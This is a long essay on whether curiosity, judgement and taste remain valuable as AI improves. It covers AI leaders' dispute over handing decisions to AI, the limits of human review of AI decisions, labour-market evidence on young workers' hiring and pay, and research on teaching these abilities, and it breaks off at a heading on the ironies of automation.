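In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about which decisions people should keep. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said earlier that in "life-critical" cases "we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI made similar remarks.

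In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it. Castro points out that Altman's stated position is close to Amodei's, and all of these companies sell products that automate decisions. Amodei accused rivals of using phrases such as "human control" without changing what they build.

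Making a law is clearly governing and driving a car is clearly completing a task, but many judgements fall between the two. A system that decides how urgently one patient needs care is completing a task. If it does so for a whole country, it is also applying one view of how bad a missed emergency is compared with a wasted trip to hospital. Under Amodei's principle, people would decide how to weigh those two mistakes, and AI would estimate how likely each one is. People would then keep the half of judgement that involves deciding what matters. This may not protect many jobs, because one committee can set the weighting for everyone.

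This argument is weaker for curiosity. According to Mills, Amodei predicted in 2024 that AI systems could lead research groups and give people orders. On that view, AI could also choose what to study.

### Signing without the skill to disagree

Suppose a bank's software refuses 100 loan applications a day, 5 of them wrongly, and a loan officer must confirm or overturn each refusal. If she can't tell which refusals are wrong and confirms them all, the five applicants are no better off than without her. If she overturns five a day at random, then in four days she will approve, on average, one applicant who deserved a loan and 19 who did not. An officer who could recognise three of the five mistakes, while wrongly overturning two good refusals, would do the applicants more good than harm. Only the last officer corrects errors in any useful sense. Earlier experiments on people overseeing AI showed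 that few reviewers can do this when the machine is much better than they are.

European regulators recognise this problem in their guidance on Article 22, which says that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This protects judgement in principle, but a company can more easily show that its reviewers attended a course than that they know when to disagree. If AI became better than every available reviewer, perhaps nobody could fully meet the standard.

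A human signature may also give people someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they hardly control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A loan officer who confirms 100 refusals a day without understanding them is accountable only in this sense, and punishing her would not improve the next decision.

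Other purposes of human review don't require the reviewer to outperform the software. An applicant may want somebody to listen to her and explain the refusal. The officer might ask why her income fell last year and learn that she was on maternity leave, which wasn't in the software's data. Asking takes some curiosity and a few minutes. A reviewer with authority and time can do this even if the software predicts defaults better, but one without the time can do little more than sign off on the software's decision.

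Sometimes people have a moral right to decide that doesn't depend on skill, as when patients choose their own treatment or voters choose a government. They would still have that right even if a machine could choose better for them.

Many paid jobs could come to work the same way. If AI read scans better than any radiologist but the law still required a radiologist's signature, a hospital would have to hire people with a licence, even if someone without one had better judgement. It would also have a reason to hire as few as possible, and one radiologist can sign several hundred scans a day if nobody expects her to study them. The hospital would have little reason to pay a licensed radiologist more for having better judgement.

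## Do employers pay more for these abilities?

A hospital that needs a radiologist only because a rule requires her signature has little reason to pay for her judgement. Most employers face no such rule, so whom they hire and what they pay are a better test of whether curiosity, judgement and taste are gaining value. Career advice mostly relies on what employers say they want, which is much easier to find out than what they pay for.

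### What employers say they want

The World Economic Forum's survey of late 2024 is the most familiar evidence. The employers surveyed came from 22 groups of industries and averaged about 14,000 workers, so small firms can have had little influence on the results. CapeTowner (2025) reports scores of 69% for analytical thinking, 57% for creative thinking, and 50% for curiosity and lifelong learning.

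The World Economic Forum reports a score of 83% for curiosity among insurance and pension companies. The survey combines curiosity with lifelong learning, so the score doesn't distinguish employers who want staff to retrain from those who want them to ask original questions. Employers expected AI and big data to grow in importance faster than any other skill. Quality control had become less important to them since 2023, although some economists expect the checking of work to become scarce.

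Job advertisements show a similar pattern. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that American demand for resilience, curiosity and willingness to learn has tripled since 2022, while demand for fluency with AI has grown elevenfold. The tripling could be from a low base, such as from one advertisement in 100 to three. Maria Flynn of Jobs for the Future said in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News that even advertisements for IT support ask for people who communicate well and take the lead.

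Job advertisements are weak evidence of demand because employers can easily add a word to one. Emma Wiles and John Horton (2025) found that generative AI can lead employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them.

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers and 52 AI specialists between January and May 2025. The workers rated how much human involvement they wanted in computer-based tasks from their own jobs, 844 tasks in all, and the specialists rated how much the same tasks needed. The scale ran from 1, where an AI agent does the task alone, through 3, an equal partnership, to 5, where the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. On 47.5% of tasks, the workers wanted more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and on the remaining quarter the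 workers wanted less than the specialists thought necessary.

Editors were the only occupation whose members mostly chose level 5. Workers in arts, design and media welcomed automation for only 17.1% of their tasks, compared with 46.1% across all sectors. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, so their answers partly reflect preferences that employers may not share. The specialists gave level 5 only to mathematicians and aerospace engineers. Within 18 months AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so such ratings go out of date quickly.

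Shao and colleagues also ranked skills by the average wage of the jobs that use them and, separately, by how much human involvement the specialists thought they needed. Analysing data ranked high for pay but much lower for human involvement, while several organisational and interpersonal skills did the reverse. Decision-making and judging quality were among the top ten for human involvement. Shao and colleagues see this as an early sign that the skills employers value may shift. However, the wages are from May 2024 alone, so they can't show whether pay for any skill is rising. They are also wages for whole occupations, so the salary of a financial manager who approves loans goes into the averages for both making decisions and motivating subordinates.

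### What employers have paid for

The economist David Deming reported in 2017 that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of American employment between 1980 and 2012, while the share of jobs that needed mathematics but little contact with people shrank by 3.3 points. He also compared two generations of young workers and found that social skills added more to pay in the later one. His measures of social skill were rough. For the older generation he used how sociable people said they were and how many clubs and sports they had joined at school, and for the younger one he used questionnaire answers about extraversion. Social skill is also a different ability from curiosity, judgement or taste.

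Deming's 2021 study covers decision-making, which is closer to judgement. He classified occupations by how much deciding, planning and problem-solving they involve. Between 1960 and 2017, the growth in earnings over a typical American career more than doubled, and the age at which earnings peak rose from the late thirties to the mid-fifties. A substantial part of this change came from the spread of jobs that involve a lot of decision-making, where pay keeps rising for longer.

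Deming's explanation gives some reason to doubt that the trend will continue. In his model, experienced workers make better decisions because they have seen the results of many similar ones and so predict better. If he is right, employers were paying partly for prediction, which AI makes much less expensive. His data also end in 2017, before employers could use language models.

Andrew Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2023) measured decision-making in individual people instead of occupations. They gave workers in the United States and Denmark a game in which they assigned imaginary employees to tasks to get the most done. Workers who scored higher earned more, even after the researchers adjusted for education and intelligence. This is unusually direct evidence that employers pay more for one kind of judgement. But the game has right answers, so it doesn't test the ability to decide what matters.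 The study also tested workers only once, so we can't tell from it whether the pay advantage is growing.

Elina Mäkelä and Fabian Stephany (2024) studied how AI affects demand for skills, using 12 million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2023. Employers advertising AI jobs were nearly twice as likely as others to ask for skills such as resilience, agility or analytical thinking. Advertisements for data scientists offered 5% to 10% more pay when they also asked for resilience or a grounding in ethics. Where AI jobs were multiplying, demand for such skills also rose in other jobs, while demand for skills such as customer service and reviewing text fell. Mäkelä and Stephany estimate that the increase in demand for skills that complement AI was up to 50% larger than the fall in demand for skills it replaces.

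Employers may not be paying extra for the skills themselves. A large bank may be more likely than a small start-up to mention ethics in a job advertisement, and it may also pay more for every job. Most of the advertisements appeared before ChatGPT, and people who build AI systems may differ from the lawyers and designers who now use AI.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring AI use by what people ask Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth in occupations with high AI use fell 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and not statistically significant among top earners. If high pay is a sign of judgement, judgement protected wages without raising them. But pay is a very rough sign, since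 it also reflects qualifications, bargaining power and luck.

There are hardly any figures on what employers pay for taste. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, estimate that a piece of graphic design by a person costs about 150 to 3,000 rupees, while an AI image costs from less than one rupee to about ten. They expect AI to produce drafts and variants while people keep "authorship, taste, and final judgment", but they offer this as an illustration and don't estimate what designers earn by choosing. A client who pays a designer 3,000 rupees buys both the drawing and the choosing, so the price doesn't show how much was for each.

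### Fewer beginners

The newest evidence compares workers by age, because older workers usually have more experience and so, perhaps, better judgement. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. In data up to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

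Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Nor did firms dismiss more young people in exposed jobs, where departures fell. They hired fewer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. Employment of workers over 40 rose slightly in occupations where people mostly work with Claude.

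The researchers' closest measure of judgement is an index of tacit knowledge. It combines the experience and on-the-job training that an occupation requires with activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Among mid-career and senior workers, employment grew faster in occupations that scored high on it, even after the researchers allowed for education. That fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge but not knowledge gained through practice. But the index also includes mechanical knowledge, so a job repairing engines could score well without requiring much of what career advisers mean by judgement.

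Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates across ages and levels of exposure to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. Among older people changing jobs, starting pay rose modestly faster in exposed jobs, as one would expect if firms were competing for experience. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so it could understate the reward for senior judgement.

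Findings on software developers' pay depend on the data used. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute, an American research group, and the charity Girls Who Code, which found that advertisements for beginners in software development fell by 27% in four years while senior developers' pay rose sharply. In the ADP records, by contrast, base pay after ChatGPT's release grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference later shrank. Firms may have cut back most on their lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those who remained.

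Young people can lose income even if no job's salary changes. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. For example, if 100 graduates would each have earned $60,000 in an office, but 20 of them have to take other jobs at $40,000, the group's average pay falls by almost 7% even though the office salary hasn't changed.

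The Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US made a wider estimate in their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, they put American white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million lower than if it had kept growing at its 2005–2019 rate. They attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the first place". In industries that use AI widely, the share of vacancies open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it was almost unchanged.

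The total depends heavily on what counts as white-collar work. The institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, counted jobs in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services for *Three Million Missing Jobs* and found a shortfall twice as large.

### Other explanations

If AI made judgement more valuable, we would expect firms to keep experienced people and hire fewer beginners. Several other causes could produce the same pattern, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them. Using firms with records since 2018, they compared how employment of workers aged 22 to 25 changed in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

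| Factors allowed for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and accounting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. The test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

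Education matters much more, since allowing for it halves the gap. The −8.0 estimate, which allows for all three factors, could be due to chance. The larger estimate is better if AI is replacing what graduates learned at university, because allowing for education then removes part of AI's effect. The smaller one is better if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. The payroll records don't show which is right.

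Earlier over-hiring explains some of the fall. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since dropped about 30, so about 17 points of the drop go beyond reversing the pandemic boom. Axios reports in *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) that white-collar industries had been cutting jobs for three years, starting well before recent advances in AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that part of the early decline had other causes. When they allowed for each firm's overall growth or decline, the effect became significant only in 2024.

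Some economists blame remote work, because beginners are harder to train remotely. Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) describes two papers that make this case, and McKinsey Quarterly reports that New York Federal Reserve economists estimate remote work accounts for much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. In the payroll records, remote work explains little of the gap. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026), who used online career profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more.

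The payroll firms may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll sample. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey it was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. According to *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and part of it comes from a recent change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

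Studies using other data disagree too. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found that American firms adopting generative AI hired fewer juniors while senior employment kept growing. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found practically no effect on earnings or hours in any of the exposed occupations they studied. The Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). The Yale result is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no general loss of jobs. A decline among people in their early twenties hardly shows in a national total.

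Finally, firms may be holding on to the staff they have. Suppose a firm has 15 employees aged 22 to 25 and 85 older ones, nobody leaves, and it stops hiring. Four years later it has 100 older employees and no young ones, although its managers never compared employees' judgement. Hiring and departures have both fallen across the American economy since 2022, so this is probably happening. But it can't explain the whole gap, because hiring of young people fell further in jobs exposed to AI than elsewhere.

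Even if AI caused that extra fall, judgement may not have become more valuable. A firm might stop hiring junior analysts because a model now does their work, and keep its senior analysts because a model can't yet do theirs, without needing any more senior judgement than before. The payroll records fit this explanation well. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while growth in the less exposed groups ranged from 5% to 16%, depending on age. Experienced people in exposed jobs therefore did about as well as other people, which is not evidence of a rising premium for their judgement.

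### Choosing a career on this evidence

No data series measures taste or curiosity directly. A direct test would follow people in the same job, such as book editors, have independent judges rate their choices without knowing who made them, and check whether the pay gap between the better and worse choosers was widening. Without such a study, data on age and job titles can show at most that employers still favour experienced workers. The reason might be judgement, but it might also be knowledge of the firm, a network of clients, or managers' reluctance to dismiss colleagues.

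Experience doesn't guarantee a rising salary. The Burning Glass Institute and New York University tracked 1.3 million mid-career professionals over 25 years, and CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 white-collar workers is stuck in a mid-career stall* reports that 24.2% of them went at least five years without a promotion or a meaningful raise. Most of those years came before chatbots, so AI can't be the main reason.

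For someone choosing a first career, the chance of getting in matters as well as the eventual pay. Suppose one occupation pays £80,000 at age 45 but only half of those who train for it get a first job, while another pays £60,000 and nine in ten get one. If those who miss out earn £30,000, people who train for the first occupation will earn £55,000 on average and people who train for the second will earn £57,000. A growing premium for judgement or a further drop in hiring could easily reverse that order.

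The evidence supports choosing occupations in which people mostly work with AI over ones in which they mostly hand tasks to it, though the data on this cover only a few years. It gives little reason to choose an occupation because its employers say they value curiosity. An applicant would learn more by asking a firm how many beginners it hired last year and how many are still there.

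## Can schools teach them?

Advice to cultivate curiosity, judgement and taste is useful only if people can get better at them. Researchers have tested whether they can in hundreds of classroom experiments on judgement and dozens of trials on curiosity, but have studied taste much less.

### Judgement

Schools usually teach judgement as critical thinking, which means questioning claims, weighing evidence and reaching a defensible conclusion. This covers how to estimate what is true much better than how to decide what matters.

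In 2015 the education researcher Philip Abrami and colleagues pooled 341 results from studies of teaching critical thinking. They measured each effect as the difference in average score between students who were taught critical thinking and students who weren't, divided by the spread of individual scores. The Technical University of Munich's Clearing House Unterricht summarizes the main figures for teachers in *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023).

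| What the tests measured | Results pooled | Average effect | An average student would rise from the 50th percentile to the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking in the students' own subject | 97 | 0.57 | 72nd |
| Knowledge of the subject | 140 | 0.33 | 63rd |
| Critical thinking in general | 341 | 0.30 | 62nd |
| Willingness to think critically | 25 | 0.23 | 59th |

The gain in critical thinking was nearly twice as large on tests in the students' own subject as on general tests. Thinking skills may not transfer fully to other subjects, though the subject tests may also have resembled the lessons more closely. Students also learned more of the subject, so the time their teachers spent on critical thinking doesn't seem to have reduced what they learned about it.

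Teachers got some of the best results by combining class discussion, realistic problems and individual mentoring. The average effect was 0.57, though this is based on only 19 results. Poor research methods explain little of the overall effect. In Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023), the effect is 0.39 where researchers only tested one group before and after the lessons, and 0.30 where they assigned students at random. Unpublished failures could be inflating the overall effect, as they seem to have done in research on creativity training.

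*Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), another pooled analysis, reports that university students also make substantial gains in critical thinking during a normal college education. But programmes to improve critical thinking across a whole curriculum did not necessarily add lasting gains. People also probably mature between 18 and 22 whether or not they attend college.

Forecasting provides a cleaner test, because forecasts can be checked against events. Between 2011 and 2015, Philip Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, entered forecasting tournaments run by American intelligence agencies. The team randomly assigned volunteers to receive either less than an hour of training or none (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). The volunteers then answered questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

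The training taught forecasters, among other things, to start from a comparison class. To predict whether a government will fall this year, a trained forecaster first estimates how often similar governments fall in a year, perhaps one in ten, then adjusts for the news. Forecasters who said they had used this principle were more accurate. A module on political knowledge, which covered powerful people and institutions, showed no such benefit.

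Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters' in each of the four years. In the first year, scores averaged 0.38 with training and 0.42 without, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the right answer a 56% chance instead of 54%. Because forecasters' scores differed little from one another, this small gain amounts to 0.3 to 0.6 on the scale used for critical thinking. An hour's training therefore did at least as much for forecasting as a typical course does for general critical thinking.

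Experience without training did little, since untrained volunteers who returned for another year were no better than untrained newcomers. The volunteers were also unusual students, with an average age of 41, and about two-thirds had done some graduate study. Chang and colleagues counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so if the training discouraged weaker forecasters from answering that many, its true effect is smaller. The training shows that people can improve their judgement, but not that they can stay ahead of AI, since even the best forecasters no longer have a clear lead over it.

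### Recognising the same problem twice

The psychologist Daniel Willingham is a well-known sceptic about teaching people to think. In an essay on the American literacy website Reading Rockets, he asked whether critical thinking can be taught and answered "not really". Willingham (2019) took a milder position in *How to teach critical thinking*, a paper for the New South Wales education department. He accepted that teachers can teach particular thinking skills explicitly, but found the evidence mixed on whether students apply those skills to new problems.

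People have long hoped that schools could teach these skills. Nineteenth-century teachers recommended Latin because they thought it trained the mind to be logical. The psychologist Edward Thorndike tested this by comparing pupils' scores in autumn and spring, and found that those who took Latin gained no special advantage, as Willingham recounts in *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020). Chess and music lessons have also disappointed people who hoped they would raise general intelligence.

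A classic experiment suggests that people can understand an idea without noticing where it applies. Researchers asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when rays strong enough to do so would also damage the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people had just read about rebels capturing a fortress in the same way, by splitting up and converging on it. Most of them still failed to solve the medical problem, but nearly all succeeded when the researchers mentioned that the story might help.

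The same thing happens with statistics. People who would never call a die loaded after two throws will decide that a student is bad at mathematics after two poor tests.

Students can get better at noticing when a solution they have seen fits a new problem. In one experiment, business students read one story about a shipping dispute between companies and another about two friends planning a holiday. The same kind of contract resolved both. Two weeks later, students who had been told to compare the stories were more likely to use that kind of contract on a new problem than those who had only read them.

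Practice also helps, but Willingham recommends three to five years of it for any skill meant to last. Some principles are useless without knowledge of the subject. Most science students can recite the rule that the two groups in an experiment should be alike except for the treatment. To apply it to an experiment on memory, they have to know which differences between people affect memory. Experts have the same problem outside their own field. Neurologists, for example, are poor at diagnosing heart disease.

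In the forecasting project, one short course improved predictions on topics from Syria to the euro. The project is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because every question in the tournament plainly called for a forecast, so participants didn't have to notice that the training applied. A manager who has taken the same course may not think to use it when a colleague tells her over lunch that a project will surely finish by June.

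Willingham's argument weakens the case for learning judgement instead of a subject. A student who wants good judgement about buildings will probably get it from years of studying buildings and from explicit lessons in how people misjudge them.

### Curiosity

Many educators believe that school makes children less curious. In *The Case for Curiosity* (2013), an article published by ASCD, an American association of teachers and school leaders, the psychologist Susan Engel describes watching lessons in suburban elementary schools. Kindergarten classes produced two to five questions or explorations in two hours, and fifth-grade classes often produced no questions.

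Surveys show a smaller drop. *Social and emotional skills across socio-demographic groups* reports on a 2023 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. On average, 15-year-olds described themselves as less curious than 10-year-olds did, but the gap in curiosity was smaller than the gaps in trust, energy and optimism. Both studies compare different children at different ages, and teenagers tend to judge themselves more harshly. Age is not the only factor, since in Helsinki and Bogotá both age groups reported less curiosity in 2023 than the same age groups had in 2019.

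Engel suggests that older children may ask less because fewer things surprise them. Adults also discourage questions. She heard a ninth-grader ask whether there was anywhere in the world where no one made art, and the teacher cut her off with "no questions now, please; it's time for learning". In BOLD's *Why aren’t students curious in the classroom?*, Jamie Jirout reports that her team assessed 286 preschool and fifth-grade lessons and never saw a teacher prompt pupils to come up with questions. ASCD's *Curiosity is fleeting but teachable* reports that when other researchers put a box with 18 drawers of curious objects in classrooms, how much children explored it depended mainly on how much the teacher smiled and talked encouragingly. Children in a quiet class may therefore be very curious but have nobody inviting them to show it.

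The best trial of teaching curiosity took place in Türkiye. *Nurturing Childhood Curiosity to Enhance Learning* (Alan and Mumcu, 2024) covered 134 primary schools and about 11,000 pupils. Teachers at randomly chosen schools learned to arouse curiosity before explaining a topic, for example by showing a short video about the mysteries of space before a lesson on the solar system. At the end of the year, each child received ten tokens to spend on a booklet of rare facts or keep for other gifts.

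Children in the programme offered about 0.1 standard deviations more for the booklets and scored 0.07 standard deviations higher in science. That is enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and the gain was still there almost three years later. *Nurturing Curiosity to Enhance Learning in Turkey*, from the poverty research network J-PAL, puts the cost at $3.47 per pupil, which makes even a small gain good value. But the children became keener only on the science booklets, which matched the lessons, and did no better in mathematics or Turkish.

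Other trials report larger effects. Across 41 randomised trials with 4,496 children and adults, attempts to raise curiosity had an average effect of 0.57, or 0.49 after correcting for small-study bias. Nearly all of them measured curiosity about something specific, such as which city a photograph showed, rather than a lasting tendency to be curious, which is probably harder to change.

Teaching students to ask good questions is easier than making them want the answers. In a study of more than 900 chemistry students, Zvia Kaberman and Yehudit Dori gave some of them a short course in classifying and constructing questions. Afterwards, these students were far better than their classmates at questioning claims about topics such as a chocolate diet.

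Loewenstein's idea that curiosity comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge fits the results of an experiment with trivia questions. People were most curious when they thought they nearly knew the answer, but how much they learned depended more on what they actually knew beforehand. A teacher can create a gap by asking a question before the lesson. Chan and Ahn (2023) pooled studies of such questions and found that they improved learning of the material they covered (an effect of 0.54) but not of anything else (0.04). Curiosity, like judgement, seems to develop separately in each subject.

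### Taste

People who write about cultivating taste largely agree on the method. Carter lists exposure to variety, practice in putting qualitative judgements into words, feedback from the people those judgements affect, and a slowly growing store of examples. Rowe, in *Creation is trivial. Evaluation is not*, advises studying good and bad examples to work out why each succeeds or fails, and adds that taste does not improve automatically with practice. Neither offers evidence from trials, but experiments support parts of the method.

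Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork (2008) showed people paintings by twelve little-known artists, either one artist at a time or mixed together. People who saw them mixed were much better at recognising who had painted a new picture, although most thought they had learned at least as well from one artist at a time. Mixing probably helps because it draws attention to the differences between artists. Recognising a style is not the same as judging it, but an editor has to notice how two paragraphs differ to have a good reason for preferring the better one.

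Aaron Meskin and colleagues (2013) came closer to testing judgement. They repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose pictures of cosy cottages sold in huge numbers but were despised by critics. The more often the students saw the pictures, the less they liked them, which did not happen with paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. If the result is general, looking hard at a lot of work may improve taste without any teaching. But the study was small and covered only two painters, and the students may have tired of Kinkade's pictures faster because they are so alike.

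Critiquing other people's work seems to help students improve their own. Kristi Lundstrom and Wendy Baker (2009) had some students in English writing classes review other people's essays while others learned to use reviews they received. Over a term, the reviewers improved their own writing more. Researchers in higher education call this ability "evaluative judgement", which Joanna Tai and colleagues (2018) define as the capability to decide how good one's own and other people's work is. They recommend developing it through self-assessment, peer review, feedback, marking criteria and annotated examples. Many art and architecture schools have long taught through critique, with students defending their work in front of teachers and classmates.

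In nearly all such teaching, a teacher or expert sets the standard, and students succeed by moving towards it. Hume thought good judges develop this way, but on Bourdieu's view students mostly learn the preferences of the powerful. The teaching also works less well the more teachers disagree. Academic reviewers often agree little more than chance would predict, and a student can't learn much from two tutors who give contradictory marks. Taste is easiest to teach in fields where good judges agree, but AI can also learn it most easily in those fields.

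### What schools and universities are changing

Nils Gilman, an editor at the magazine Noema, makes the case for the liberal arts in *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI* (2026). He expects AI to take over most work that people do at a keyboard, but thinks this will change human work without ending it. He predicts that the most prized workers will "decode a sea of outputs", find what is significant and turn it into action that others trust.

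A history degree teaches people to ask who wrote a document and why, but it doesn't necessarily make them good at choosing between forty advertisements. The general claim that the humanities sharpen judgement resembles the old claim about Latin, and the evidence on whether skills transfer from one field to another counts against it. Gilman's argument is stronger for students who learn a humanities subject and also practise its methods on the kind of work they want to do.

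International bodies have put similar aims into official frameworks. The OECD's Learning Compass (2019) lists three abilities students need to shape the future: creating new value, reconciling tensions and dilemmas, and taking responsibility. The second is close to deciding what matters. In 2024 UNESCO published a framework of AI competencies for students that covers human agency and citizenship as well as technical skills.

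A framework that sets goals for schools is not evidence that anyone knows how to reach them. When Engel gave teachers a list of qualities, many circled curiosity as one of the most important, but when she asked them to write their own list, almost none mentioned it.

The best-publicised curriculum changes of 2025 and 2026 were about using AI. Beijing's schools began giving pupils at least eight hours of AI lessons a year in autumn 2025. Ohio State University announced that all its undergraduates, starting with the class of 2029, would learn to use AI in their own field, and Purdue University made basic competence with AI a graduation requirement for students entering in 2026. Such courses may teach students to question an AI's answers, but they fall far short of the years of comparison and critique that the evidence suggests develop judgement and taste.

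### Less content or more?

Some educators conclude that schools can teach fewer facts and spend more time on thinking, now that AI supplies facts on request. Carter's complaint about professional education lends this some support. Carter says students mostly solve problems somebody else has fully specified, in timed exams with known answers, and rarely practise deciding what the problem is.

Willingham's research suggests that these skills depend on knowledge. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and facts they have just looked up take up that space. A chess expert sees a king, a castle and three pawns in a corner as a single defensive position, while a beginner with the rulebook open sees five pieces. Knowledge also helps people think of questions. A student who knows nothing about the American Revolutionary War can get an AI to explain a 1779 letter in which General George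 Clinton asks George Washington for supplies, but she is unlikely to wonder why an army in its fifth year of war was still short of them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In Abrami's results, students who had lessons in critical thinking also learned more of the subject, so teachers don't have to choose between teaching thinking and teaching content. But schools can't cover everything and also give students time to practise it. Willingham reports that within three years students forget roughly half of what they learned well in half a school year, so teaching a long list of topics once is a poor use of time. The evidence supports teaching fewer topics in more depth and returning to them over several years. An official review of England's curriculum took a similar position in November 2025. It kept knowledge at the centre and recommended cutting the time pupils spend in GCSE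 exams, which they take at 16, by about a tenth.

Someone still has to decide which topics to drop, and the decision depends on what people think school is for. Willingham points out that schools express their values in what they teach, even when they refuse to choose.

### Reasons that better machines wouldn't remove

People play chess for enjoyment even though a phone can beat them, and they can be curious for the same reason. In another essay, Hume recommended delicate taste as a route to happiness. He argued that people can't control most of what happens to them but can largely choose their books, amusements and company, and that someone with taste gets more out of all three.

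There is a little experimental support for teaching curiosity. In *Smartphone based program for enhancing curiosity and its associated virtues* (2025), a small randomised trial, people who used an app to practise curiosity reported more meaning in life and more creative activity than people on a waiting list for it. Only the version that also taught mindful attention reduced boredom. People who know they are getting a treatment often feel better for that reason alone, so the trial is only suggestive.

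Citizenship is a second reason. Carter draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who read Kant's account of taste as a model of political judgement. She thought that to judge well, people must imagine how a decision looks to others and then defend their opinion to them. Voters will need this kind of judgement, however accurate AI's estimates of the odds become, if people are to decide how to weigh a missed emergency against a wasted trip to hospital. Teacher-guided discussion is among the better-tested ways to teach critical thinking, with an effect size of about 0.4. But the tests measure reasoning, and there is no agreed way to score a student's priorities.

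People also need to be able to check what AI says. This need will shrink if AI stops making mistakes, but an accurate answer can still leave out what matters to the person asking. Suppose a patient asks whether an operation is worth having, and the AI gives her correct survival rates but doesn't mention that many survivors can no longer live alone. To notice the omission, she needs to know that living alone matters to her and be curious enough to ask another question, but she doesn't need medical training.

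## Does relying on AI weaken them?

A patient can question an AI's answer without medical training, but to overrule it, a doctor needs skill she has built up by treating patients herself. If AI does most of that work, she may get out of practice, and younger doctors may never develop the skill. Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models existed.

### The ironies of automation

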